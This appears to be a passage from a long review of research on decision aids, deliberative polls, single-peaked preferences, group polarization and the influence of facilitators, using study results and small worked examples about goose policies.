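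RNAO's *Evidence Profile Q1*, which a Canadian nursing association prepared for its guidelines, gives the numbers behind the first row. Of the 4,860 people who used an aid, 45% made an informed choice that matched their values, compared with 28% of the 4,517 who had usual care. Results varied widely between trials, and about 92% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. In the earlier trials that Munro and colleagues pooled, the share of usual-care patients whose choices matched their values ranged from 12% to 67%. Patients surely differ from one decision to another, but different ways of scoring probably also widened the range.

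Aids can also raise this outcome just by teaching people facts. Suppose that 70% of people choose in line with their attitudes whether or not they use an aid, and that an aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 65%. If knowledge and matching are unrelated, the share who make an informed, matching choice will rise from 28% to 46%. Those figures are almost the same as the pooled ones, even though people's choices match their attitudes no more often than before. The aids in the real trials may well have improved matching too, but the pooled figure can't show by how much.

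Witteman and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of thinking about values, because most of the 43 trials they reviewed compared a decision aid that included an explicit values exercise with one that didn't. In 18 of the trials, participants only imagined having to make the decision. In the 11 trials that measured whether choices matched values, the exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their values by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 6). They also slightly reduced decisional conflict, or how uncertain and ill-informed people feel about a decision. The two reviews measured different things, but the small effect suggests that most of the benefit of decision aids comes from their information.

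Van Til and colleagues are more doubtful. They looked only at exercises that produce numbers, and included small development studies as well as trials. They describe the evidence that these exercises improve decisions as "sparse and mixed". Only three of the seven controlled studies that measured decisional conflict found that the exercise lowered it. They thought the studies were too different to pool, and many had tested only whether patients could complete the exercise. A later trial, *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), found that the exercise helped patients choose in line with their values but did not make them feel clearer about those values or less conflicted.

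### Values and choices that adjust to each other

Even a real improvement in matching may not mean that patients chose according to values they already had. Witteman and colleagues found that the exercises most likely to produce matching choices were those that calculate how well each option fits the patient's answers. They suggest that this may be partly because the exercise resembles the measure of success. If a website tells a patient that her ratings point to lumpectomy and she then picks it, she may have been persuaded or may just have gone along with the website. Van Til and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that showing people such results improves matching.

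Values can also adjust to fit a choice. Sepucha and colleagues surveyed women on average two and a half years after their diagnosis, by which time a woman who had a mastectomy may have come to see peace of mind as the reason for it. Treatment also seems to have affected how women approached the questions. About 11% skipped the item about removing the breast for peace of mind, far more than skipped most other goals, and 94% of those who skipped it had had a lumpectomy. In *Mind the gap*, a study of men with localised prostate cancer, researchers asked patients about their priorities after diagnosis but before they chose a treatment, to avoid the distortion that typically follows important decisions.

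The type of exercise can also change what people say matters to them. Witteman and colleagues summarise a trial by Pignone and co-authors on prostate cancer screening. Men who made a series of choices between hypothetical tests became slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important consideration, while men who rated and ranked the considerations gave it more importance. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened. A researcher could therefore find that the same plan matched a man's values after one exercise but not after the other.

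Researchers can reduce the influence of a decision aid's recommendation by recording patients' values before the aid shows any result and recording their choices days later. Researchers have to ask about those values again to find out whether patients have since revised them to suit their treatment.

### Patients followed over time

Few researchers have compared patients' choices with their stated values. Van Til and colleagues found 11 studies that compared the treatment patients chose, or meant to choose, with the one their answers predicted. Only two measured the intended choice both before and after the exercise. The bowel screening study did so for its 46 participants. After using the aid, five people who had wanted screening decided against it and two switched the other way, so the share in favour fell only from 67% to 61%. The study had no comparison group.

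People's values do shift over months without any aid. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people who rated the importance of six aims for their care three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% gave a stable rating to extending life, compared with at least 80% for each of the other five, such as being comfortable or staying out of hospital. The other aims had less room to change, because most people rated them as important every time. Many decisions about treatment near the end of life depend on how much the patient values extending life, so the least stable rating was for the aim where patients most need stable values. Only 64 of the 82 participants remained at 24 weeks.

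*Impact of Timing on Measurement of Decision Quality and Shared Decision Making* describes a survey of breast cancer patients at four centres, one month and one year after surgery. Many patients' scores for knowledge and involvement in the decision changed a lot between the two surveys, but the increases and decreases balanced out. Patients at a clinic that used formal decision support were better informed than the others after one month, but not after one year. If patients keep to their values only while they remember the facts behind them, any effect of decision support on those values might also fade.

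Longer trials have mostly measured how patients feel about their decision. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* reviews aids for women with gene variants that raise their risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In a 2017 trial by Metcalfe and co-authors, decisional conflict fell from about 26 points at three months to 21 at a year, whether or not women had used the aid. An earlier trial, by Schwartz and co-authors, found that an aid reduced decisional conflict among women who were undecided at the start, but not significantly among those who had already decided. This is consistent with aids mainly helping people who do not yet have a preference.

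Regret is closer to a measure of stability, because one item on the standard scale asks people whether they would make the same choice again. Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret between people who used decision aids and people who had usual care. Of the five trials of explicit exercises in Witteman and colleagues' review that reported on regret, three found that the exercise reduced it and two found no effect. In one trial the reduction appeared only a year after patients had acted on their decision, so trials that stop after a few weeks could miss it.

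Regret also depends on luck, since a woman whose cancer returns may regret a lumpectomy that fitted her goals. Sepucha and colleagues found that women whose treatment matched their goals were no more confident in their decision, and regretted it no less, than women whose treatment did not match. But fewer than 50 women had a treatment that did not match, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

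Witteman and colleagues recommend that future trials report decisional conflict, the decision itself, its match with the patient's values, and regret after a long enough delay. Their list does not include a second measurement of the patient's values. Adding one would take little extra work, since researchers who contact patients a year later to ask about regret could repeat the original ratings in the same questionnaire, for patients with and without the aid.

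## Whether discussion gives people's rankings a shared structure

A patient's choice only has to fit her own values, but a group choosing among three or more options may have no settled answer even if every member has one. Suppose three people rank three policies for wild geese.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cath | C | A | B |

Ann and Cath prefer policy A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cath prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair holds a vote between two of the policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, A beats B but then loses to C. Even if nobody's ranking ever changed, the group's decision would still depend on the order the chair chose. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and the political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that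 they make the results of majority voting close to meaningless.

### Rankings on a line

Cycles cannot occur if everyone's ranking fits one shared line. Suppose policies A, B and C run from cheapest to most expensive. A ranking fits this line if the person has a favourite and likes the other policies less the further they lie from it in either direction. Someone whose favourite is A must put B second and C last, while someone whose favourite is B can put either of the others second.

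When three policies are arranged on a line, a ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle policy last. Ann puts C last, Ben puts A last and Cath puts B last, so whichever policy is in the middle, one person's ranking does not fit.

Preferences are single-peaked when one line fits everybody's ranking. If Cath changed her ranking to C, B, A, the line A–B–C would fit all three rankings. The three people would still have different favourites, but B would now beat both A and C. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, the favourite of the person in the middle of the line beats every other option.

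Large groups almost never meet this condition in full, so researchers measure how close they come. Proximity to single-peakedness is the largest share of people whose rankings fit one common line. For Ann, Ben and Cath's original rankings it is two thirds, the lowest possible figure for three options if nobody ranks any two equally. At least one of the three options must be ranked last by no more than a third of the people, and putting that option in the middle of the line leaves at least two thirds who fit. The minimum falls to one third with four options and 2/15 with five.

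### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

David Miller in 1992 and Dryzek and List in 2003, among others, argued that discussion makes preferences more single-peaked. They reasoned that people in a discussion have to defend their preferences with reasons others can accept, which tends to bring out what the dispute is really about. List calls the result meta-agreement, where people agree on the question that divides them without agreeing on the answer.

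List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, use electricity to show how this could happen in three steps:

1. Participants come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but dearer, and wind is cleaner and dearer still, so they all place the options in the same order.
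3. Each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

The same pattern could appear with much less thought if politicians already argue along a single line, because participants who copy the ranking of a politician they support will have rankings that fit that line too.

### Thirteen issues before and after a weekend

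List and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls, in which people ranked three to five options before and after a weekend of discussion. Some polls covered two issues, so there were 13 issues in all. The researchers grouped the issues by how much public attention each had received before the poll.

| Attention beforehand | Issues | Average proximity before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
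| Low: electricity policies in Texas, sharing of tax revenue around New Haven | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate: goals for electricity supply in Texas | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High: the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Across all 13 issues, proximity rose by 0.10 on average, but not because people came to agree on a favourite option. List and colleagues in effect measured this agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen participants would have the same favourite. That chance rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average.

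The researchers had expected little change on the prominent issues, on the theory that years of public debate had already brought people's rankings close to a single line. The starting figure of 0.75 is less high than it looks, because all three of those issues had three options, which makes the minimum 0.67. List and colleagues also rescaled the measure so that the minimum counts as 0 and a perfect fit as 1. On that scale the prominent issues started at only 0.27, hardly above the 0.23 of the obscure ones. The figure for the prominent issues did not rise after discussion, although it had plenty of room to.

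Proximity rose more among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend. On the ten issues where the polls included enough factual questions, it rose by 0.15 among the better-informed half and by 0.05 among the rest. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the others. List and colleagues take this as evidence that learning, and not just copying politicians, produced the gains. The evidence is suggestive, but people who do well on factual questions probably also know best where politicians stand, so they may be the most able to copy them.

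Part of the gain may come simply from more people having a single first choice. In three of the Texas polls on electricity policy, only 67% of participants had one before the weekend, compared with 97% afterwards. By definition, a person without a single first choice does not fit any line. Among people who had one, the share who fitted the best line in those three polls fell from 59% to 54%. Over all 13 issues, the same adjustment cuts the average gain from 0.10 to about 0.05. Forming a preference where there was none is a real benefit, and it is what advocates say deliberation does for unfamiliar subjects, but it is different from giving existing preferences a shared structure.

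The practical benefit is also hard to see in these polls. On all 13 issues, one option already beat every other by majority vote before the weekend, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. In a million simulated votes on three options, List and colleagues found that a clear winner is more likely when proximity is higher, so discussion may still help prevent cycles. But the winning option changed over the weekend on eight of the 13 issues.

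### The New Haven experiment

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used an experiment to separate the effect of a deliberative poll's formal sessions from that of the reading and talking participants do beforehand. In March 2002, 133 people from 15 towns in the New Haven area of Connecticut met to discuss two issues. One was whether the local airport should expand its passenger flights, keep them as they were or end them. The other was whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses, with options ranging from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing.

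The researchers randomly assigned participants to 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue-sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone ranked the options in the first interview, after the first session, and at the end of the weekend. By Saturday midday, everyone had received the same briefing papers and had the same chance to talk to their families, but each half had formally discussed only one issue.

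On revenue-sharing, proximity rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the whole period, and the timing of the rise followed the discussions.

| Change in proximity on revenue-sharing | Discussed it first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| First interview to Saturday midday | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Saturday midday to the end | −0.02 | +0.21 |

This is the best evidence that the discussions themselves help to give people's rankings a shared structure. Counting only people with a single favourite hardly changes the result, since the share whose rankings fitted the best line still rose from 57% to 82%. Preparation at home seems to have played a much smaller part, since the gain among people who had not yet discussed revenue-sharing was 0.07.

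Revenue-sharing was an easy case, however, because its four options already formed an obvious line, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. The sessions also included questions to panels of experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to other participants from that of hearing experts. On the airport, proximity rose only from 0.77 to 0.81, and the formal discussion seems to have had little or no effect.

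Farrar and colleagues attribute the difference to public attention. In the year before the poll, the area's most widely read daily newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue-sharing seven times. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people's views on a prominent issue may already be well informed, or may be so entrenched that a weekend of discussion can't change them. The second possibility fits the rescaled figures better, since rankings on the prominent issues were still far from fitting a single line. With only two issues, though, any other difference between them could also be responsible.

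### How much a shared line demands

Meta-agreement appeals to many theorists because it seems to require less than full agreement and to leave more room for different views. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) dispute both claims in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*. They argue that the idea tacitly requires several demanding kinds of agreement, not that it is incoherent.

Suppose a group agrees that a decision about factories is a matter of productivity. If everyone wants more productivity and agrees on which options provide it, they will all rank the options the same way. To disagree along a single line, they need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness, and they must agree that any option that is more productive than another is also less fair. They must also mean the same thing by both words and share the same beliefs about what each option would do. Many political disputes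 are about these points. For example, people who all support gender equality may disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it.

Ottonelli and Porello argue that full agreement can in some ways be easier to reach than a shared structure, because people can support the same ranking for different reasons. Feminists and liberals with different ideas of an equal society, for example, have backed the same gender quotas. Ottonelli and Porello also worry that participants whose rankings do not fit the shared line will look irrational. A ranking of wind first, coal second and gas last does not fit a line from cheap to clean, but someone who holds it may have a reasonable concern that the line leaves out, such as relying on imported gas.

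Their objection applies more to the explanation than to the measured gains. List and colleagues recorded people's rankings, not how they thought about the issues, so the rise in proximity shows only that more people fitted a common line. They did not claim that participants agreed perfectly on what was at stake. After the Texas weekends, between 50% and 69% of participants fitted the best line on electricity policy. The rest may have been confused or cared about something else.

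Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members adjust their rankings to each other. Discussion tended to bring rankings closer to a looser version of single-peakedness, which allows people to be indifferent between several favourites. But when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not members came to agree on what was at stake.

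Someone can create a cycle by moving towards another person's view. Suppose Ann ranks the goose policies A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, A, C, and Cath ranks them C, A, B. Nobody puts A last, so all three rankings fit the line B–A–C, and A beats both of the others. Cath then persuades Ben that C is better than A, but he keeps B as his favourite, so his ranking becomes B, C, A. This brings back their original cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If Ben had adopted Cath's whole ranking, C would have won outright.

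The simulations show that discussion can create cycles, but not how often this happens in real discussions. In the polls that List and colleagues studied, no majority winner disappeared after discussion. But their participants were volunteers at a moderated event and may have been less attached to their opinions than people arguing elsewhere.

### Whether reasons and rankings match

Single-peakedness concerns only how people rank the options. Another measure, intersubjective consistency, also takes their reasons into account. It is the degree to which people who share considerations also share preferences. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure it in four steps:

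1. Each person sorts about 20 to 40 statements on the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and ranks a handful of policies.
2. For each pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely their views on the statements correlate, and then how closely their rankings of the policies correlate.
3. They compare the two correlations. A pair is perfectly consistent if they are equal.
4. They combine the results for all pairs into an index for the group. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and random answers would give about 0.

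Suppose Ann and Ben are discussing a road through a rainforest. To keep the sums short, each rates only five statements, from 2 (agree) to −2 (disagree), and ranks five plans for the road.

| | Ann | Ben | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five statements | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 1, 2, 0, −2, −1 | 0.8 |
| Ranks of five plans, before discussion | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 2, 1, 3 | −0.6 |
| Ranks of five plans, after discussion | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 |

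Before the discussion, Ann and Ben agree on most of the considerations but rank the plans in nearly opposite ways. The correlation between their views is 0.8 for the considerations and −0.6 for the plans. If we plot the pair as a point with these correlations as its coordinates, its distance from the line where the two are equal is (0.8 + 0.6) / √2, or about 0.99. After the discussion, the distance is zero. It would also be zero if Ben disagreed with Ann about every consideration and ranked the plans in exactly the reverse order. A pair therefore scores well whenever they disagree about the plans as much as they disagree about the considerations.

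The road example comes from a jury of twelve in Far North Queensland, Australia, that considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, which runs through the Daintree rainforest. Their index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. At the start, the jurors agreed on the considerations more than their rankings of the plans suggested. Niemeyer and colleagues think misleading claims by both environmental and development interests had kept people from connecting their concerns to a plan.

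The index rose in 16 of 19 forums, and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level in 11 of them. The average change across the forums was a rise of 0.14. Nearly all the forums were made up of ordinary citizens. Some of the studies are hard to interpret because many participants are missing from the data. The analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated.

Most of the forums also had no comparison group. In Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, while it fell from 0.40 to 0.28 among 20 people who answered the same questions twice without deliberating. This comparison favours deliberation, but it also shows that, without any discussion, the index for a small group can move by nearly as much as the average gain. In an Australian jury on genome editing, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.47, which left the jury about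 level with a comparison group of people who had never met, whose index went from 0.43 to 0.45.

To prepare participants to work together, some organisers only introduced them to each other or told them the rules, while others had them work out their own rules for the discussion. In the 11 forums where participants worked out their own rules, the index rose by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.06 in the other eight. Niemeyer and colleagues found that this preparation mattered more than any other feature of a forum, especially for complex subjects. This is plausible, since people who trust each other may listen more carefully. However, the type of preparation was not randomly assigned, and organisers who took more care over it may also have taken more care over everything else.

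Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain the gains in the index. If members conformed only in their policy rankings, they would agree more on the rankings than on the considerations, and the index would fall. They acknowledge that conforming on both would raise it, but the pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent.

### A property of the group

Both measures describe how a group's answers fit together on one occasion, not whether any member's answer would stay the same. Suppose that in June, Ann ranks the goose policies ABC, Ben ranks them BAC, and Cath ranks them CBA. In July, Ann ranks them CBA, Ben ABC, and Cath BAC. In both months, everyone's ranking fits the line A–B–C and B wins, but nobody has kept the same ranking. Conversely, the members of the group in the original cycle could all keep their rankings while the group had no winner.

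A shared line might still make individuals' rankings more stable. Someone who remembers that the options run from cheap to clean, and that she is at the clean end, can reconstruct her ranking without remembering it. Researchers who test this by asking people to rank the options again would have to allow for chance. Four options have 24 possible rankings, but only eight fit any one line, so people picking at random would repeat their ranking one time in eight if they kept to the line, compared with one time in 24 if they didn't.

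The New Haven data could provide a first test. The people who discussed revenue-sharing on Saturday morning ranked the options at midday and again on Sunday, and proximity in their half hardly changed in between. Farrar and colleagues report the proximity figure and the average change in attitudes, but not how many of these people gave the same ranking both times. Comparing that number with the share who repeated their airport ranking over the same day would not settle the matter, because they discussed the airport in between, but it would show whether a group can keep its shared line for a day while its members change position on it.

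## Group polarization, conformity and domination

Members of a group may come to agree because they have learned the same facts, or because some of them have followed the others. Critics of deliberation worry that people often change their answers for social reasons that have little to do with the merits of the question. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish three changes that critics fear and define each so that researchers can test for it.

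### Three ways a group can move

Suppose the members of a group rate a proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), with 5 as neutral. Homogenization means that the standard deviation of their ratings falls. Group polarization means that their average moves towards the end of the scale it was already nearer. Domination means that their average moves towards the initial average of the group's socially advantaged members. Luskin and colleagues count men, better-educated people and richer people as advantaged.

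The table shows four people's ratings of a plan for a new goose reserve. Ann and Ben went to university, and Cath and Dan did not.

| | Ann | Ben | Cath | Dan | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1.41 |
| After, with homogenization only | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.71 |
| After, with polarization only | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 1.41 |
| After, with domination only | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1.41 |

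A rise in the average to 7 is polarization, because the group already leaned in favour. A fall to 5 is domination, because it brings the group to the two graduates' starting average. If the graduates had been the members most in favour, the rise to 7 would have been both polarization and domination.

The definitions describe only where opinions end up, so a group can show domination even if its graduates hardly spoke. Conformity, which means changing an answer to match other people's, is one cause of homogenization, and learning the same facts is another.

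### Why discussion might push people outward

Psychologists first noticed group polarization in decisions about risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, found that groups discussing hypothetical dilemmas recommended more risk than their members had recommended on average when alone. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found a similar pattern in political attitudes. French school students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their mildly unfavourable view of Americans became more unfavourable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on this research in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), where he called the pattern "a striking empirical regularity".

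Sunstein relies on two explanations of group polarization. One is that members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose five people lean towards the reserve, and each knows three reasons for it and one against. If none of their reasons overlap, each person hears 12 new reasons in favour and four new ones against. Someone who weighs up these reasons will support the reserve more strongly, even if she doesn't care what the others think of her.

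The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Someone who thought she was a keen supporter of geese may find that her support is only average for the group, and raise her rating to be above average again.

Experiments have found some support for both explanations. In 1975 Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur told people what others had chosen, then had some write arguments about the same choice and others write about a different one. Only those who wrote about the same choice shifted their own choices. In 1978 David Myers found that people could also shift, by a smaller amount, after merely seeing how others had answered.

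The two explanations have different implications for stability. A person can remember a good argument a month later, but the wish to keep up with a group may fade after the person leaves it.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

In 2005 Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Sunstein brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Their paper *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (2007) reports that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

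*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that after groups tried to agree on a joint verdict, the opinions people gave anonymously also became more extreme, and more alike within the liberal and conservative groups. Because these opinions were anonymous, the shift was probably not just people going along with the verdict in public. Random error is also an unlikely explanation, since it would not be expected to push liberals one way and conservatives the other.

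Polarization combined with homogenization is worrying because it leaves each side more united and further from the other. If Boulder's average rose from 7 to 8 and Colorado Springs's fell from 3 to 2, the gap between them would widen from 4 points to 6. The combined average would stay at 5, so a pollster who looked only at that figure would conclude that nothing had changed.

In *Going to Extremes*, Sunstein (2009) extends the argument beyond politics to people's economic decisions and where they choose to live. He warns that groups that cut themselves off can discredit whatever outsiders say, so that nothing interrupts their polarization, and that terrorist networks often work this way. The Colorado study supports the first step of this argument, but it does not show how far people would move if they kept meeting, because its participants attended a single event and then returned to contact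 with people outside their groups.

### Juries and money

Group deliberation can also make judgments about money less predictable. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens, who decided how severely to punish a defendant. When jurors rated severity on a scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, consistent with group polarization. When they awarded damages in dollars, juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had favoured before deliberating. The researchers think this happens because arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one.

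Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman found that deliberation made jury awards more erratic and unpredictable, even though a jury of about six people should give a steadier award than a single juror because individual errors partly cancel out. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that discussion makes answers more stable, although it concerns verdicts that groups had to agree on. The awards also involved other people's money, whereas someone deciding what to pay for geese is limited by her own budget.

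### Mixed groups in deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for all three effects in 21 deliberative polls, most of them in Britain and the United States. The polls covered 139 policy issues and had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The table shows the results converted to a scale from 0 to 10. A negative size means the average change went in the opposite direction.

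| Effect | Cases in which it occurred | Average size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.13 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.22 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.08 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.13 |
| Domination by the better off | 48.5% | 0.00 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | −0.15 |

Homogenization was slightly more common than its opposite, but polarization and domination were less common than their opposites. The average movements were all tiny. If five people in a group of 20 each moved one point towards the middle, the group's average would move by 0.25, more than the average movement in these polls. The exact figures are best checked against Luskin and colleagues' 2024 erratum.

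These averages are small even though individual ratings changed by about 2.0 points per issue on average. The better educated moved 0.57 points towards the starting average of the less educated, who moved 0.23 points towards that of the better educated. Some of this convergence would happen without discussion, because chance differences between two groups' answers tend to shrink when people answer again.

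The results are strong evidence against the claim that any discussion will push people towards the extremes, but weaker evidence for the researchers' further conclusion that people changed their views mainly by weighing the merits. Luskin and colleagues reason that social pressure would produce all three effects on average, whereas careful thought should produce each about half the time. But social pressure might have moved a group towards an extreme while careful thought moved it towards the middle, so that the two partly cancelled out. Luskin and Fishkin have also long organised deliberative polls, so a test by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful.

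### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants stayed in the same mixed groups of about 13 and rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions over about the same period without deliberating.

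The researchers focused on 26 proposals that already divided the parties sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme. After the weekend, the two parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26. Relative to the control group, which hardly changed, the parties came significantly closer on 20 proposals.

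| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35, 6.49 | 4.61, 4.58 | 1.74, 1.91 |

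The gap between the parties can narrow even when one party moves away from neutral or the group as a whole polarizes. On refugees, Democrats moved further from neutral, but Republicans moved more in the same direction, so the gap shrank. The parties also came closer together on the trade agreement, but in a group made up equally of average Democrats and average Republicans, the mean rating would have gone from 5.7 to 7.4, which is group polarization by Luskin and colleagues' definition. Sunstein's theory and the Dallas results are therefore partly about different things.

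On all 26 proposals, the group that started at 0 and the group that started at 10 moved closer together. Some of this could have happened without deliberation, since people at the end of a scale can only move inward. But the narrowing was still significant on all 26 after the researchers allowed for the control group's changes.

Participants also came to like the other party more. On a 0-to-100 scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings fell by less than a point. The researchers suggest that people on opposite sides get on better when they meet as equals and share a task, such as agreeing on questions for the experts. Some of the weekend's effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again.

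### What differs between the settings

Fishkin and colleagues think that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments, so a balanced discussion gave them new reasons to move towards that side. Conservatives in Colorado Springs heard mostly reasons they already agreed with, whereas Republicans in Dallas heard reasons that were new to them. The mix of arguments people heard can therefore explain much of the Dallas result as well as the Colorado one.

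But the settings differed in several ways at once. The Colorado groups were like-minded and tried to reach a verdict. The Dallas groups were mixed, had balanced materials and trained moderators, and did not have to agree. The organisers of deliberative polls also discourage votes and shows of hands, and collect final answers in confidential questionnaires. Luskin and colleagues argue that members of a group aiming for consensus have an obvious reason to move towards each other's views, and that even an informal show of hands can push people towards the emerging majority. The mock juries, which had to agree on an award, fit this argument.

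Two Finnish experiments suggest that talking with like-minded people doesn't by itself make opinions more extreme. In 2015 Kimmo Grönlund and co-authors reported that people with similar views on immigration showed little polarization when they deliberated together in moderated groups. In 2019 Kim Strandberg and co-authors found that like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and discussion rules. If these results hold elsewhere, facilitation and rules can limit polarization in like-minded groups. They can't supply arguments that nobody in the group knows, so such groups probably also need balanced materials.

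### What each effect does to stability

A group can make its members' answers much more stable but still arbitrary, because the answers depend partly on which group each person happened to join. The table assumes that answers vary for three reasons: people's own views, their group's influence, and random error. It gives each a variance and assumes that the group's influence lasts until the researcher asks again.

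| Which two answers we compare | Own views | Group's influence | Slips | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers without any discussion | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |
| Two answers after the same discussion | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 / 9 = 0.89 |
| Answers the same people would give after discussions in two different groups | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 / 9 = 0.44 |

Discussion raised the correlation between test and retest from 0.50 to 0.89, so answers look much more stable by the usual retest. But a person's answer after discussion depends heavily on which group she joined. It would agree less with the answer she'd have given after a different group's discussion than two answers given without preparation agree with each other. The study of Colombian fishers found no such group influence on money offers, but it had only six groups.

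Domination is harder to detect by repeating the deliberation with new groups. If every group moves towards the views of its graduates, the new groups will do the same, and the overall average will be much the same even though graduates had more than their share of influence. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the final average with what different kinds of participants said at the start, as Luskin and colleagues did.

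Polarization can make answers look more stable simply by pushing them towards the end of the scale. If someone's true rating is 10 out of 10, random error can lower her answer but not raise it, so many errors will leave it at 10. If she gives the same rating a month later, she may have firm reasons for it, or the scale's upper limit may have kept her answer the same.

Deliberative polls could measure how much answers depend on the group, because their organisers assign people to groups at random. The groups' averages should differ only by chance before the discussion, so a larger spread afterwards would show how much the groups had diverged. In Luskin and colleagues' figures, a group's average moved by 0.9 points in one direction or the other on a typical issue. By a rough calculation, if 15 people changed their ratings by 2.0 points each, independently and in random directions, their average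 would typically move by about 0.5 points. Much of the rest may be movement that all the groups in a poll shared after reading the same briefing papers, so the influence peculiar to each group could be small. Testing this would require comparing groups within the same poll on the same issue.

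## The influence of facilitators, expert witnesses and briefing materials

The organisers of a deliberation decide who runs the discussion, which experts attend and what everyone reads beforehand. Whether the same people would have reached the same view with another facilitator, witness panel or briefing is a question about reliability across organisers rather than across days. A person can give the same answer when asked again later, even if that answer depended on who ran the discussion or which group they joined.

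### Comparing organisers

People can be introduced to an issue only once, so researchers have to compare similar people who were introduced to it differently. The most direct way is to randomly assign groups to facilitators scripted to argue either for or against the reserve, then compare the groups' final answers.

If facilitators behave as they normally would, researchers can still look at how much the groups differ, provided each facilitator leads more than one group. The table shows invented average ratings (0 to 10) of a goose reserve in four groups.

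| | Facilitator P's two groups | Facilitator Q's two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitators matter | 7.4 and 7.2 | 5.2 and 5.0 |
| Facilitators don't matter | 7.4 and 5.2 | 7.2 and 5.0 |

Both rows contain the same four averages, but the facilitators account for 99% of the variation between groups in the first row and 1% in the second. If P and Q had each led only one group, we could not separate the facilitator's influence from that of the group's members. Even if 50 facilitators led two groups each and had no effect, chance would make them appear to account for about half of the variation on average (49/99).

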